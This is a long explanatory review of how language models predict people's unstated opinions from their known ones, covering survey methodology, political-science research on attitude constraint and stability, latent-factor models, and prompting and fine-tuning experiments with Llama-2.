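# Predicting People's Unstated Opinions with Language Models, and What It Means for Aligning Assistants

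## What it means to predict an opinion a person has not stated

Opinion extrapolation is the prediction of a person's or group's view on one topic from their views on other topics. Researchers now study it mainly with large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a piece of writing will continue. Suppose a user has told an AI assistant, over several conversations, that they oppose new gun restrictions and want religion to play a larger part in public life. The user, who has never mentioned housing, now asks about a new law that would allow apartment blocks in neighbourhoods of detached houses. The assistant could still guess their view, because the two opinions suggest an American conservative and its training text included plenty about what conservatives think of zoning. But a conservative might welcome the law as a defence of property rights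 or dislike it as an intrusion on local control, so the guess could easily be wrong.

The case raises the questions of whether a model can make such guesses reliably and what an assistant may do with them. The assistant could use the guess to choose which parts of the law to explain first, to tell the user what they would like to hear, to talk them out of their position, or to write to the city council in their name. A guess that is good enough for deciding what to explain first may not be good enough to justify signing a letter for the user. Even a correct guess about how to sway someone doesn't settle whether the assistant should try.

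### Opinion, stance and topic

*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of opinion with three elements: an object of thought, an agent, and the agent's construction and evaluation of that object. Some social scientists distinguish an attitude, which is a lasting orientation toward the object, from an opinion, which is the visible expression of that attitude. Ma and colleagues treat the two as synonyms and reserve "value" for deeper ethical and cultural beliefs, which usually change more slowly.

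Researchers who study social media usually call an opinion a "stance", and their programs label a post as for, against or neutral toward a named target. Stance differs from tone. In an example from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), someone who calls a policy "harsh but necessary" takes a negative tone but a supportive stance. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, add that a stance is generally a public statement while an attitude is a private evaluation, and that the two need not agree. A model that learns from posts or survey answers therefore predicts what a person would say, which is usually related to, but not the same as, what they think.

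A topic is a subject, such as gun control or housing, that covers many questions. Topics have no natural boundaries. For example, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) sorts the same 1,498 survey questions into 23 coarse categories and also into 40 finer ones. Below, the known opinions are the views of a person that the model has before it predicts, and the target question is the one whose answer it must predict.

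### How a language model arrives at an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. This is a conditional distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each x is a token. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. If "eat" replaces "come", "bananas" becomes the more likely of the two. The text that a user or researcher supplies is called the prompt. Including a person's known opinions in the prompt likewise makes some answers to the target question more probable and others less.

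Multiple-choice questions suit next-token prediction. Santurkar and colleagues give the model a question with lettered options, record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token, and ignore all other continuations. They then rescale these probabilities to add up to one. If A has a probability of 0.30, B has 0.10 and the rest goes to words that are not options, the rescaled answer is 75% A and 25% B. Other researchers let the model write a full reply and then classify the text. The two methods can give different results for the same model, as Ma and colleagues point out, so a score depends partly on which method the researcher used.

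Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself, because developers continue its training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, describe a form of fine-tuning that developers use to make models follow people's wishes. People rank alternative outputs, a reward model learns from the rankings to score new outputs, and those scores guide the further training. A reward model therefore already predicts opinions, since it estimates what people will approve of, and a personalised one does this for a single user.

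### Survey answers as the reference

To score a prediction, researchers need the person's real answer, or ground truth, which usually comes from an opinion survey. Experts choose the topics and word the questions carefully, respondents choose from a fixed list of answers, and the data include facts about each respondent. Much of the American work relies on the American Trends Panel of the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. The panel is a group of randomly selected US adults who take repeated surveys, so researchers can compare a person's answers across surveys.

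Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 5,119 of the 5,854 panelists sampled for a February survey on artificial intelligence responded, giving a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. The response rate was 3% when people who had declined to join the panel or later left it were also counted. Pollsters correct for such gaps by giving some respondents more weight than others. The margin of error applies only to totals. For a single person, the ground truth is the answer they chose that day, and they may choose a different one if asked again.

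### Four meanings of "unseen"

Researchers call a question or topic "unseen" in several situations that have little in common.

The simplest kind of unstated opinion is the answer to a question the person was never asked. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, tested three versions of this case using 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. They hid scattered individual answers, all the answers to a question in a given year, or every answer to a question in any year, then trained a predictor built on a language model on the rest. They measured how often the model ranked a random person who agreed above a random person who did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.868 for scattered answers, 0.862 for missing years and 0.701 for questions missing altogether. The score fell substantially only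 when the model had no answers to the target question from anyone. An assistant predicting someone's opinion of a brand-new housing law is in a similar position.

A topic can also be far from all of a person's known opinions. The user's views on guns and religion are further from zoning than a view on rent control would be. Zoning is unseen relative to this user, even if the model has read many articles about it. Stance researchers, including Bhattacharya and colleagues, often use "unseen" for a target that was absent from the model's training. Loh, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting User Stances from Target-Agnostic Information using Large Language Models*, tested targets that were unseen relative to the person. They gave models a user's posts that were not about the target and found early evidence that the models could predict the user's stance on it, though success varied considerably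 with the target and the number of posts.

A new event is one that happened after the model's training data end, so the data include neither the person's view of it nor the public debate about it. Predictions about new events can still be accurate. Argyle and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training text ended in 2019, yet its predictions for the 2020 presidential election matched 89% of the respondents' reported votes, presumably because most people voted for the party they had supported for years. Prediction is harder when people's opinions change. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) compared real panelists with AI stand-ins and found that approval of President Trump among the panelists fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while approval among the stand-ins was 46% both times.

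Finally, the person may have no opinion yet. Someone may ask an assistant about a housing law because they have not made up their mind, in which case a prediction can only forecast what they might conclude later. Surveys do not always identify these people. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), "no answer" can cover people who skipped a question online, people who refused by telephone and people who said by telephone that they did not know. "Not sure" is recorded separately only when it was a listed option. Researchers often exclude such replies from their main measure: Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, drop refusals and rescale the rest, and Santurkar and colleagues score them separately. A model can therefore do well on the main measure without ever identifying an undecided person. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic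 polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 19% of Americans were not sure whether the United States or China gains more from their trade and 42% said China, while 98% of the AI stand-ins said China.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Opinion interpolation means predicting a view from answers on the same or a similar topic, such as predicting a view on background checks from one on banning assault rifles. Predicting views on housing from views on guns is extrapolation. The difference is one of degree, and predicting views on zoning from views on rent control falls in between, but it affects how much we can conclude from a reported accuracy. Survey designers tend to ask related questions in blocks. If a researcher hides one question on climate change but leaves the neighbouring questions on environmental policy in the data, the model may recover the answer from near-duplicates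 and appear to have captured the person's outlook. Kim and Lee worried about this in their work on missing years and ran an additional test that removed whole blocks at once. A claim that a model predicts views on new topics needs a similar check.

### One person's answer and a group's spread of answers

A program that predicts individual opinions more accurately can be worse at reproducing the group's split. Suppose that 60 of 100 users support the housing law. A program that picks 60 users at random and labels them supporters reproduces the split exactly, but on average it is right about only 52 people (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A program that labels everyone a supporter is right about 60 people, but its labels include no opponents.

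The same gap appears with real models. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026), of the company Minds AI Labs, built panels of up to 500 simulated respondents, each with four demographic facts, and compared their totals with published surveys. Across nine comparisons, the panels' estimates of the share of people choosing each option were off by 12.39 percentage points on average. When Doudkin asked the same models to estimate those shares directly, without simulating respondents, the average error was 6.27 points, and the direct estimates were more accurate in all nine comparisons. If a model can get the totals right without simulating anyone, correct totals are not evidence that it simulates individuals.

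A language model can predict the percentage of a group that holds an opinion in two ways, which Grief-Albert and colleagues call emulation and estimation. In emulation, the model answers as one participant after another, while in estimation it states the percentages directly. On 59 economic questions, models without assistant training were better at emulation, while the assistant versions of the same models were generally better at estimation. Findings in this field may conflict partly because researchers tested different methods, with some reaching optimistic conclusions and others pessimistic ones.

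A digital twin is a language model given extensive data on one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for its synthetic polls describes making one twin for each panelist and applying the survey's weights to the twins' answers to produce group figures. Those figures were off by 12 points on average across nearly 300 questions, according to Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). Twins also do poorly at predicting individuals. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modeled on.

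Survey statisticians also predict opinions to fill in skipped answers, so that later analyses of the data stay valid. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, warn against judging methods for this purpose by accuracy alone, because that favours methods that always insert the most likely answer and so hide the uncertainty. The right standard depends on how the predictions will be used. A pollster can tolerate errors about individuals if they cancel out, but an assistant talking to one user needs to predict that user's opinion, and knowing that 60% of similar people support the law is little help.

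### Where the research came from

Argyle and colleagues introduced the "silicon sample". For each real participant in a large American election survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory that included details such as race, age, ideology, party and church attendance, and had GPT-3 complete a sentence of the form "In 2016, I voted for". The completions matched the reported vote in 85% to 89% of cases across three elections. The backstory included party, so much of this accuracy required no subtle knowledge of people. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans but between 53% and 62% for independents, where a coin toss would get about half. In another test, the researchers gave the model eleven of a participant's survey answers and had it produce the twelfth. The links between answers were about as strong as among real people. The researchers claimed that the model was faithful to groups,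 and said this did not mean it could simulate a specific individual.

Santurkar and colleagues asked whose opinions a model's answers resemble when the prompt doesn't describe anyone. They built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups, and used it to test nine models. To account for the order of the options, their score measures how far one set of answers would have to shift along the scale to match the other, divides that by the largest possible shift, and subtracts the result from one. If everyone says "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model says "a fair amount", the score is 0.67; if the model says "not at all", it is 0. On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Models trained on human feedback leaned toward the views of liberal, educated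 and wealthy people, and one of them gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers modestly closer to that group's. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to other countries with 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys.

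OpinionQA describes people mainly by the groups they belong to. In *Extrapolating to Unknown Opinions Using LLMs*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used OpinionQA's data to group people by the opinions they already held, and introduced the term "opinion extrapolation".

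## Why known opinions carry information about unknown ones

Extrapolation works only if a person's opinion on one topic helps predict their opinions on others. Political scientists were measuring this relationship long before language models existed. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) called it "constraint" and defined it as how successfully an observer could predict a person's other attitudes after learning one of them. In its example, an American who opposes expanding Social Security, the federal pension programme, is probably a conservative and probably also opposes nationalising private industry, federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes.

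### Where the links come from

Some opinions are logically connected. For example, nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, collect less and run a smaller deficit. People hold such combinations anyway. Converse noted that Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to insist more on cutting taxes. Thinking about related opinions together seems to make them more consistent. The psychologist William McGuire scattered the steps of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students, without mentioning that they were connected. When the students answered the questionnaire again a week later, their answers contradicted one another less.

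Few political opinions strictly entail one another, but a shared value can connect them. Someone who thinks that society advances through the survival of the fittest has a reason to oppose many kinds of public assistance. But people can draw different conclusions from similar values. The Shakers, a religious sect, prized machinery and built an early washing machine. A visitor who knew the Amish would have expected the Shakers to distrust machinery, because they dressed plainly and withdrew from the world much as the Amish do.

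Values still have considerable predictive power. *Constrained Citizens?* (Hare, 2021) used the American National Election Studies, long-running academic surveys of US voters, to estimate each respondent's left-right position. Two values, economic egalitarianism and moral traditionalism, together explained slightly more of the variation in these positions than party identification did. In 2016, values and party combined explained 73% of the variation among the most politically engaged and knowledgeable third of respondents, and 41% among the least engaged and knowledgeable third.

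Group identity can connect opinions even for people who pay little attention to politics, if the connection is simple. In 1960, almost all Americans heard that John F. Kennedy, the Democratic presidential candidate, was Catholic. According to Converse, this affected the votes of even the least politically sophisticated Protestants and Catholics. People in similar social circumstances also tend to share interests and information, and so arrive at similar combinations of views.

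Converse argued that a small number of thinkers and politicians put opinions together into packages, and that the public learns "what goes with what", often without learning why. These packages change over time. The American campaign against alcohol came to seem a natural cause for small-town Republicans, but some eighty years before Converse wrote, it had important allies on the urban left.

In *Why do liberals drink lattes?*, DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) studied links between lifestyle and politics that seem to have even less to do with logic. In the General Social Survey, American liberals were more likely to enjoy jazz and reggae and to read horoscopes, while conservatives preferred country music and gospel. They found 14,436 statistically significant correlations involving lifestyle. Demographic traits such as age, schooling and class left much of the connection between lifestyle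 and politics unexplained. They then simulated a population in which people mostly interacted with others like themselves and copied some of their opinions. This process made opinions with no intrinsic connection correlate, and it greatly amplified even tiny effects of a person's background.

A simulation of this kind shows only that social influence could produce such patterns. Political Science Now's *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes* describes a later study that found a more ordinary explanation for why liberals drink more lattes. Attitudes to globalisation explained the difference best, because conservatives tended to avoid products that sounded foreign, while income, sex and local availability failed to explain it. Some tastes may be harder to connect to other opinions. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) suggests that views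 on sports and entertainment depend more on personal experience and less on group identity than views on politics and religion do. Two survey questions can also correlate because their wording is similar.

One opinion can be a good clue to another even if changing the first would not change the second. Coppock and Green (2022) distinguish static constraint, where opinions correlate at a given moment, from dynamic constraint, where a change in one opinion changes others. They found no dynamic constraint in a sample of political elites, the group whose opinions correlate most. They suggest that elites' opinions may correlate more because others are more likely to chide them for inconsistency.

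### How weak the links were in the general public

Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the electorate, using similar questions on domestic and foreign policy. The table gives the average strength of association between pairs of answers, where 0 means none and 1 is the maximum.

| Pairs of answers | Candidates for Congress | General public |
|---|---|---|
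| Two domestic issues | .53 | .23 |
| Two foreign issues | .37 | .23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | .25 | .11 |
| An issue and party preference | .39 | .11 |

In both groups, opinions were more weakly linked across policy areas than within them, an early form of the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Even within a single area, the public's opinions were more weakly linked than the candidates' opinions were across areas.

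Some links also ran in opposite directions among candidates and ordinary voters. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to favour an active American role abroad, because both positions were part of 1950s liberalism. An observer who expected the same pattern among voters would have predicted their opinions less accurately than one who assumed no connection. A language model could make the same mistake if it learned how opinions go together mainly from politicians and journalists, who write far more about politics than most people do.

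Converse called the people with a real opinion on an issue its "issue public". None of the eight he mapped included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than 20%. Among people in the issue publics for both topics in a pair, the correlations were stronger and looked more like those of the candidates. This makes extrapolation harder, because someone may well have no settled view on a topic they have never mentioned.

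### When a correlation improves a guess

A correlation between two opinions improves a guess about one person only if it changes the guess. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people trust scientists and 400 do not, and that 80% of the first group (480 people) and 35% of the second (140 people) worry about the climate. The base rate, or the share of all 1,000 who worry, is 62%, so someone who knows nothing about the individuals should guess "worried" every time and will be right 62% of the time. Someone who knows which people trust scientists should guess "worried" for the first group and "not worried" for the second, and will be right about 480 people in the first and 260 in the second, or 74% of the total. If 60% of the second group worried instead of 35%, the two opinions would still be correlated, but the best guess would be "worried" for everyone, so knowing who trusts scientists would not help.

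If the figures were 65% and 58% instead of 80% and 35%, the base rate would still be about 62%. People who trust scientists would still be more likely to worry, and a standard significance test on a sample of 1,000 would detect the difference (p ≈ 0.025). But a majority of both groups would worry, so the best guess for everyone would still be "worried". Knowing whether someone trusts scientists would therefore not improve accuracy.

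A clue changes the best yes-or-no guess only when it moves the probability to the other side of 50%. If 70% of people who trust scientists and 50% of the others were worried, the correlation would be about 0.2, but knowing whether someone trusts scientists would not improve accuracy. Converse's average correlations for the public, on a somewhat different measure, ranged from 0.11 to 0.23. Weak correlations help more when opinion is evenly divided. If the shares were 54% and 44%, and half of all people were worried, the same clue would raise accuracy from 50% to about 55%.

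A predictor that gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no guesses can also make some use of a weak correlation. Predicting 65% for one group and 58% for the other is better than predicting 62% for everyone, but the gain is very small unless the predictor has other clues to add.

### Estimating a position from several answers

Political scientists often combine clues with a latent-factor model. The model places each person on a latent (not directly observed) scale, usually running from left to right, and gives each question a loading, which measures how strongly the answers depend on a person's position. Psychologists use the same mathematics to estimate a student's ability from test answers. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) developed a flexible version for legislative votes in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, and Hare adapted this family of models to opinion surveys.

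For a question that person i can either agree or disagree with, the model is:

P(person i agrees with statement j) = Φ(βⱼθᵢ − αⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the person's position, βⱼ is the loading of the statement, and αⱼ sets how far along the scale someone must be before they are likely to agree. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(−1) is 0.16. If the loading is zero, the person's position does not affect the answer. For questions with several ordered options, Hare uses a separate α for each boundary between neighbouring options.

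Known answers update the estimate of θ through Bayes' rule. The model starts with the spread of positions in the population and multiplies the weight of each position by the probability that someone there would have given the known answers:

p(θ | known answers) ∝ p(θ) × P(answer 1 | θ) × P(answer 2 | θ) × …

It then predicts the target question by averaging over the positions that remain plausible. Suppose, for simplicity, that half the population is at −1 and half at +1, and that every statement has a loading of 1 and an α of 0. Before any answers, the chance that a person agrees with the target statement is 50%. If the person agrees with one other statement, the chance that they are at +1 rises to 84%, and the prediction for the target rises to 73% (0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16). A second agreement raises these to 97% and 82%. Further agreements add almost nothing to the prediction, because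 even someone known to be at +1 agrees only 84% of the time.

The loading of the target question matters as much as the number of known answers. With a loading of 0.2 instead of 1, the prediction after one agreement is 55%, and perfect knowledge of the person's position on the scale would raise it only to 58%. If views on zoning have little to do with the left–right scale, a long record of someone's views on guns, religion and taxes will locate them precisely on that scale but do little to predict their view of an apartment block.

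A single scale also places a person who is conservative on economics and liberal on social questions in the middle, so predictions based on it may be wrong on both. Researchers can add a second scale, but they need more answers from each person to use it. Some patterns appear only when three or more questions are considered together. *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes* (Iannucci, Faqeeh and colleagues, 2024) gives a constructed example of two groups of ten people. Every pair of issues has the same degree of association in both groups, but the three issues together are more closely aligned in one group than in the other. A predictor that used only pairs could not distinguish the groups.

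### How the links have grown stronger

American opinions have become easier to predict from one another since Converse's time, although researchers disagree about when and why. In *Partisans without Constraint* (2008), Baldassarri and Gelman examined election surveys from 1972 to 2004 and found that people's positions on issues had become more closely aligned with their party, but hardly more aligned with their positions on other issues. In this pattern, called partisan sorting, Democrats increasingly hold the Democratic Party's positions and Republicans increasingly hold the Republican Party's. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, the sociologist Austin Kozlowski discussed his later research with James Murphy, which found that people's positions on different issues were also becoming more aligned with one another.

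Hare's data cover 24,059 respondents and 15 issues between 1980 and 2016. Over that period, none of the issues became less strongly linked to the left–right scale, and several became much more so. The strength of this link, called the issue's loading, was almost zero for abortion throughout the 1980s, so a person's place on the scale was nearly useless for predicting their view on abortion. By the end of the period, abortion's loading was about as high as that of defence spending. On abortion, the environment and health insurance, the least politically sophisticated respondents in 2016 had loadings similar to those of the most sophisticated in the 1980s and 1990s. Nearly all the growth in loadings occurred among people who could correctly say which party was further to the left, as one would expect if people learn from the parties which opinions go together.

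Iannucci and colleagues measured how much a person's opinion on one topic reveals, on average, about their opinions on all the other topics together. If eight people divide evenly on each of three yes-or-no issues, they can hold eight different combinations of views when the issues are unrelated. When the issues line up perfectly, there are only two combinations, and one answer reveals the other two. In the ANES data, alignment rose consistently over time, and party identification became more important.

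Sorting is a disputed explanation. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes an analysis of ANES data by Ojer and colleagues. They found that the gap between the parties on key issues widened over 30 years, while views within each party became more varied, especially among Democrats after 2010. The wider gap makes a party label more useful for predicting someone's views, but the greater disagreement within each party makes it less useful.

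The link between ideology and a given answer also changes over time. In Hare's model, in 1988 only people on the far left were likely to "strongly" favour laws protecting gay and lesbian people from job discrimination. For 2016, the model predicted that all centrists and many conservatives would favour such laws at least somewhat. A predictor that relied on the 1988 pattern would mispredict many of those people's answers, even if it placed them correctly on the left–right scale.

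### People who answer differently when asked again

Researchers can't expect to predict a person's answer perfectly if that person would not give the same answer twice. In a study of Americans interviewed several times over four years, usually about two years apart, Converse found that only about 13 in 20 took the same side of a typical policy question in successive interviews. Coin tosses would have produced 10 in 20. He estimated that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have done so. The public's party loyalty was much more stable than its opinions on policy.

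The pattern over time suggested that people had not simply changed their minds. If opinions drift gradually, a recent answer should predict the next one better than an old answer does. But Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. A simple model in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random produced this result. It fitted the answers to a question about government and private enterprise almost perfectly, and other questions somewhat less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds. Political scientists call the random answers "non-attitudes", a term that Converse introduced later.

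Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague survey questions make stable opinions look unstable, and in 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues showed that people's positions look much steadier when several questions on the same subject are averaged. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, replied that averaging removes random variation of any kind, including variation in the opinions themselves. They tested the two explanations with 475 people who answered four economic questions in both 1972 and 1976. Averaging all four questions raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61. But the correlation was 0.88 among people who could correctly place the presidential candidates relative to each other on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who could not do so on any. Bad questions alone would not produce such a large difference between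 people answering the same questions. From this and other surveys, Freeder and colleagues concluded that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

Identifying those people in advance is harder. General political knowledge made only a modest difference in the 1972–76 data. Michigan State University describes a 2023 study in which people's ideological identification predicted how stable their positions were, while education, age, income and interest in politics did not. An assistant therefore could not assume that an educated user who follows the news has a settled opinion to predict.

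The dispute between Converse and his critics affects how accurate prediction can be. Suppose 65% of people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question when asked twice, as in Converse's typical case. If he was right, 30% have fixed opinions and the other 70% answer at random, so half of that group repeat their answer by chance (30% + 35% = 65%). The best possible predictor would be right about everyone in the first group and half of the second, which is also 65%. If the critics were right, everyone has a real opinion but sometimes gives the wrong answer by accident. Repeat answers would agree 65% of the time if each person gave their true answer about 77% of the time (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65). A predictor that knew everyone's true opinion would then match about 77% of their answers, while their own earlier answers would match only 65%.

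Unstable answers are also weaker evidence about a person's other opinions. As Converse pointed out, an opinion that changes at random cannot correlate strongly with anything, even a perfectly stable opinion on another topic. Normalised accuracy adjusts for instability in the target answer by dividing a model's agreement with a person by the person's agreement with themselves when asked again. It does not show whether the person had an opinion to predict, and if the critics are right, it can exceed 100%.

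## How a language model is prompted or trained to predict an unstated opinion

A latent-factor model learns a question's loading from people's answers to it, so it can't predict views on a new housing law until some people have given theirs. A language model might be able to predict them without those answers, because its training text contains many people arguing about housing, guns and religion, often in the same article. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a model links opinions as real people do, first by prompting it and then by training it.

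### Turning known opinions into a prompt

The procedure starts with survey data in which the same people answered questions on several topics. The researcher picks one answer as the known opinion and a question on a different topic as the target. In one of the paper's examples, the known opinion is that science has had a mostly positive effect on society, and the target question is how worried the person is about climate change.

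The prompt is written as a conversation. The user asks about science and the assistant replies "Mostly positive". The user then asks about climate change and lists the options: A for very worried, B for fairly worried and C for not worried. The text stops where the assistant's next reply would begin. The known opinion therefore appears as the assistant's earlier answer, and the most probable continuation is one that fits it.

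The researcher then takes the model's probabilities for the answer letters and rescales them to add up to 100%, as Santurkar and colleagues did. The prediction might be 60% very worried, 30% fairly worried and 10% not worried.

To compare the prediction with real people, the researcher selects the respondents who said that science has had a mostly positive effect and counts their answers to the climate question. When several opinions are known, the researcher selects only people who hold all of them, so the group shrinks quickly. If three unrelated yes-or-no questions each divide 5,000 respondents evenly, only about 625 people share any given combination of answers.

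This procedure tests predictions about groups, although Zhang and colleagues ask whether a model can predict an individual user's opinions. A model could get a perfect score by giving the same 60–30–10 forecast for every admirer of science.

The letter probabilities may also differ from what the model would write. When the researchers checked 100 questions by hand, the model's written answer differed from the most probable letter, which was the answer scored, in 31 cases. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares several ways of obtaining survey answers from language models, and agreement with individual respondents varied strongly depending on the method.

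### Scoring a predicted spread of answers

The usual score is the one from OpinionQA, based on how far the predicted answers would have to shift along the scale to match the real ones. If the options are numbered from 1 to N, and F(i) is the share of answers at option i or below, this shift, called the 1-Wasserstein distance, is:

WD = |F_model(1) − F_people(1)| + … + |F_model(N−1) − F_people(N−1)|

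The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score is:

similarity = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

Suppose that 50% of a group are very worried about the climate, 30% are fairly worried and 20% are not worried, while the model predicts 20%, 30% and 50%. The cumulative shares are 0.5 and 0.8 for the people and 0.2 and 0.5 for the model, so the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the similarity is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.70. A second model that predicts 20%, 60% and 20% has a distance of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.85. Both models predict the wrong most common answer, but the second model's is one step from the correct answer instead of two. Zhang and colleagues average the similarity over all the target questions.

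A uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability, always scores at least 0.5. Even if everyone chose the option at one end, the probability would have to move only half the length of the scale on average.

### Predicting from a single opinion

Zhang and colleagues used the chat version of Llama-2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that Meta released in 2023. It is far weaker than current models. They gave the model a positive or negative opinion on one of five topics: climate change, gun control, birth control, same-sex marriage and religion. They then measured how similar its answers were to real people's, averaged over 20 other topics. As a baseline, they asked the same questions without giving the model an opinion.

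They also trained Llama-2 with rejection sampling, which requires a reward model. They trained the reward model on the Internet Argument Corpus, a collection of online arguments that people had rated by stance. Given two arguments on a topic, it learned to score the more favourable one higher. Llama-2 then wrote several responses about the known topic, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on the top-ranked response. For a negative opinion, they reversed the ranking. They repeated this process for three rounds.

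This training rewards the model only for expressing an opinion on the known topic. Text in favour of gun control doesn't directly teach the model what supporters of gun control think about immigration. If the model's answers on immigration still move closer to those of real supporters, it had presumably already learned from its original training text that the same people tend to hold both opinions.

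The table gives the similarity scores. The last column uses the answers of the group member who best matched the group as a whole.

| Known opinion | Uniform guess | No known opinion | Prompted | Trained | Most typical member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, positive | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Climate change, negative | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Gun control, positive | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
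| Gun control, negative | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Birth control, positive | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Birth control, negative | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Same-sex marriage, positive | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Same-sex marriage, negative | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Religion, positive | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Religion, negative | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

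Adding a known opinion to the prompt raised the score by 0.045 on average, and training raised it by about another 0.12. For negative views on climate change, the score fell from 0.40 to 0.38 with prompting, although Zhang and colleagues write that prompting helped in all circumstances. The table has no margins of error, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

After training, the model scored higher on groups with positive opinions (0.57 on average) than on groups with negative ones (0.48). The negative groups may be more varied, since even their most typical members matched their group less well. A model that reproduced a group's exact spread of answers would score 1, so the typical member's score is not a true upper bound, although Zhang and colleagues call it one.

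The researchers repeated the experiment with film ratings, predicting a person's views on ten other genres from whether that person liked or disliked adventure, romance or fantasy films. Prompting improved the score in all six cases, and training improved it further. For people who liked romance, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.42 with prompting and to 0.61 with training.

### Whether the training revealed stored links

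Another possible explanation for the gains from training is that it weakens a model's tendency to favor one answer letter, which could raise the similarity score even if the model learned nothing about which opinions go together. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, found that the chat version of Llama-2 7B tends to put most of its probability on one letter, such as A, whatever the question. Its predictions for demographic groups were further from the real answers (a distance of 0.308) than a uniform guess was (0.178).

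To separate the explanations, one could train a model to favour gun control and compare its answers on other topics with those of both supporters and opponents. If its answers moved equally close to those of both groups, the training would have made them more humanlike in general. The published tables compare each trained model only with the group that shares its opinion, so they don't rule this out.

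The average over 20 topics may also hide large differences between them. *Beyond Demographics* (2024) describes an experiment on 18 topics from two unrelated clusters, one of partisan issues and one of beliefs about things like ghosts. Giving a model a person's opinion on one topic brought its answers closer to that person's on related topics but not on unrelated ones. Prompting and fine-tuning had similar effects. Large improvements on a few closely related topics could therefore raise an average even if most topics barely improved. An assistant that knows a user's view on rent control might better guess their view on zoning, even if knowing their view on ghosts would not help.

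### Three known opinions and a written argument

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the model three known opinions at once and asked it to support its predicted answer with an argument. They added a second reward model, which learned to recognise good arguments from 30,000 examples that people had rated, and fine-tuned Llama-2 on responses that ranked highly for both opinion and quality. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, graded the final arguments from 1 to 5. The results for the chat version were:

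| Method | Similarity | Argument quality |
|---|---|---|
| No known opinions | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| Prompted with three opinions | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| Trained for opinion only | 0.66 | 2.7 |
| Trained for argument quality only | 0.42 | 3.3 |
| Trained for both | 0.71 | 3.9 |

The rise to 0.71 is weaker evidence of stored links than the first experiment's result, because the researchers trained the model to match real people's answers. But they kept the training topics separate from the test topics, so the model could not memorise the answers.

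Training the model only to predict opinions produced worse arguments than prompting did. The grades are only roughly reliable, since GPT-3.5, which graded the arguments, agreed with human judges on 82% of 50 pairs and tended to prefer longer arguments. A persuasive argument also may not be the real reason for the model's prediction.

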